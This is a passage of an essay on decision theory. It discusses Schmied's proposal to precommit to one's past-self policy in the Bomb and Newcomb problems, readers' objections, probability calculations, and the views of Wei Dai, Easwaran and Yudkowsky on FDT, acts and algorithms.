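Several of Schmied's readers liked the idea of the great commitment but were sure they would break it. One said he would pay a few hundred dollars for his past self's sake, or a larger sum if he didn't need it to live, but he would not burn to death for it. He said "I can't precommit that hard" and accepted that he would therefore end up cleaning glitter out of his living room.

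In Bomb*, a limit of this kind leaves him with only a few hours of cleaning, but it could do him more harm against a blackmailer. A blackmailer who knows that he will refuse to pay only when the threatened harm is worth less than $10,000 to him can threaten something worse, so he is protected only from smaller threats.

Another reader doubted that the great commitment requires taking Left, because he was sure that his present self, who is not facing the boxes, would precommit to not dying. But avoiding every risk of death, however small, would be a very unusual preference. People routinely accept risks far greater than one in a trillion trillion to save an hour's work. If he accepts such risks too, he would have committed to Left. He may mean that he could not make himself keep such a commitment.

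The bomb is evidence that he is right about this. In an alternative ending to Schmied's story, the agent wonders how strong her commitment ever was. The Predictor knows her better than she knows herself, so it is more likely that she is about to fail than that it has made a mistake. She takes Right and, as a penance, spends a week picking up the glitter with tweezers.

Suppose that the day before, she was 99.9999% sure that she would take Left. When she sees the bomb, there are two explanations to compare:

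she will take Left and the Predictor erred: 0.999999 × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 10⁻²⁴

she will take Right and it was correct: 0.000001 × 1 = 10⁻⁶

The second is more likely by a factor of a billion billion. Anyone who sees the bomb should therefore be almost certain that she will break her commitment, whatever she believed about herself before. Schmied's ending, in which she keeps it and burns, is possible but extremely improbable. But this doesn't tell her what she ought to do. If she reasons that she has evidently failed already and may as well take Right, she does what the Predictor expected.

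A further objection relies on uncertainty about decision theory itself. One reader found one-boxing easy, because even someone who thinks two-boxing is correct might take one box in case she is wrong, and has little to lose by it. Taking Left in Bomb* is the opposite, since she loses her life if she is wrong. Suppose c is her confidence that she ought to act as she would have precommitted to act. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect Predictor, one-boxing is $999,000 better if that view is correct and $1,000 worse if it isn't. She should take one box when

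999,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

or c > 0.001. Now suppose that in Bomb* the cleaning is as bad as losing $100, and her life is worth $10,000,000 to her. Taking Left is better when

100c > 10,000,000(1 − c)

or c > 0.99999. Someone who is 99% sure that she ought to keep the great commitment should still take Right, and someone who is 99% sure that she should take both boxes should still take one.

This is close to what many people want to say about the two cases. It also gives them a rule that treats the size of the loss differently, which neither Gauthier nor FDT supplied. But it adds amounts that measure different things, the value of a policy before the prediction in one theory and the value of an act after it in the other. The Predictor can also foresee that she will hedge, so she will find a bomb and spend the evening cleaning. She would have reason to bind herself not to hedge if she could.

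Readers also disagreed about how hard the commitment is to make. One thought that it would take real time and effort, that people function fine without it, and that future AIs would be better placed to worry about it. Schmied thought it might be "as easy as flipping a switch", since it depends on a moment of understanding. His post invites readers to make the commitment together on a count of three. One of them complained that part of his brain began trying to comply while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to do so without thinking it through. He accepted that nobody acquires such a commitment just by reading a sentence.

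Even someone who could keep the commitment might want a reason to. Besides loyalty to one's past self, Schmied suggests that keeping commitments may be central to being an agent, because people can make plans only if they can expect their future selves to cooperate. This is a good reason for the traveller to pay the driver, since he will want to rely on his own plans later in life. But it is a poor reason for the agent in Bomb* to take Left, because she will never make another plan if she does. If she takes Right, she will have years of plans to make, even if she trusts herself a little less.

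### Giving up the word "rational"

Wei Dai objected instead that Schmied was asking people to give up the argument over what "rational" means so that their recommendations would be easier to accept. Dai considered winning that argument more important than the recommendations, partly because he had little idea what concrete recommendations this kind of decision theory makes. He said he was confused about what "rational" means, but took it to be a core part of what people should do. He thought there might be a more elegant account on which people should simply do what is rational at all times, and until someone ruled that out, he saw no sense in conceding that "we should force our future selves to be irrational".

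Schmied replied that he meant commitment theory only for conversations with people who reject UDT and FDT, where it can help to discuss smaller claims before the deepest disagreement. If everyone accepted commitment theory, he said, the debate would move from Newcomb's problem to metaphysics.

Schmied also offered a version that gives up less, on which rationality has two facets, one for decision theory and one for commitment theory. Dai asked whether there was any reason to believe this other than to make the view more palatable. He worried that it would win supporters in the short run but leave people more confused in the long run, and asked whether Schmied had tried it in conversation. Schmied had not, but he argued that decision theorists already recognise two facets, because they classify theories both by whether they are evidential or causal and by whether they are updateless.

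That classification doesn't support him. A theory that is both evidential and updateless still gives one verdict in each problem. If rationality has two facets, the agent in Bomb* gets two verdicts, Right from decision theory and Left from commitment theory, and she still needs to know which to follow. Schmied's original version at least gives a clear answer, that taking Left is irrational but she should have made herself do it anyway.

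A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* sided with Dai, asking why anyone should add "epicycles" to decision theory instead of working out the right answer and moving on. But nobody has worked it out yet, since Dai's theory still lacks a satisfactory treatment of logical facts and FDT lacks an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output. The objection gives people who expect to solve these problems a good reason not to concede the word "rational" yet. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks FDT's advice in Bomb is wrong, because that person gives up nothing by accepting Schmied's terms.

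### Acts and decision procedures

If followers of FDT do concede the word, they may have little left to defend. One reader argued that FDT has always been what classical decision theory recommends to someone who first commits to an algorithm and then follows it. In this reader's view, FDT's only interesting claim was that decision theory requires people to think this way, and the rest is "pretty trivial". Schmied agreed that FDT claims more than commitment theory, but thought the extra claim makes little practical difference. He describes his three posts in *Decision theory and metaphysics* as mostly synthesis that many experts will find obvious.

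The philosopher Kenny Easwaran gave a more favourable account of what remains. He thinks CDT and EDT evaluate acts, whereas FDT evaluates algorithms for making decisions. He compares such an algorithm to what the statistician Leonard Savage called the one "grand" decision, a plan for every contingency in a person's life. CDT and FDT judge by what would happen if the agent did the act or ran the algorithm, while EDT judges by correlation. Easwaran believes CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about algorithms. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, contrary to what people naturally assume.

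He said that he had been gesturing toward this idea in his academic work, and cited Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear's *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (2026), published in *Theory and Decision*, as the recent example. He compared the situation to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. An act utilitarian judges each act by how much good it does, and a rule utilitarian judges it by whether it follows the rules that do the most good. The best rule may forbid an act that would do more good on a particular occasion.

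Yudkowsky replied that this is a common misunderstanding. In FDT, the agent's algorithm is fixed, and she asks what its output should be. MacAskill's example of people who burn followers of FDT at the stake shows how this differs from evaluating algorithms. FDT is a terrible algorithm to have in that society. But a follower of FDT deciding what to do there takes her algorithm as given, and no output will save her if the others punish her for the algorithm itself. In Newcomb's problem and the desert, the payoffs depend only on what the algorithm outputs, so both ways of thinking recommend the same policy. Yudkowsky is right about what his theory says, but Easwaran's distinction still holds, because one can ask separately which act is best and which output would be best wherever the algorithm runs.

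Easwaran's view also has a problem with timing. He judges an algorithm by what running it would cause, but a causalist who adopts a better algorithm on Tuesday can't change Monday's forecast. To get FDT's verdict, he has to suppose that she had been running it all along. A plan for every contingency in her life might affect Monday's scan, but even a plan that began at birth would come too late to affect a prediction based on her genes.

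Schmied disagrees with Easwaran. He thinks followers of FDT and UDT are making the stranger claim that the act that looks irrational in the situation is correct, and that they are right but have not properly explained why. The commitment theory he recommends to sceptics is much closer to Easwaran's position than to his own. Its main addition to Easwaran's two evaluations is advice about what to do when they conflict. On Easwaran's account, someone can know that the best algorithm would pay the driver and that the best act is to keep the money, and still not know what to do at the cash machine. Schmied advises her to become attached to the commitment beforehand, strongly enough that she will pay.
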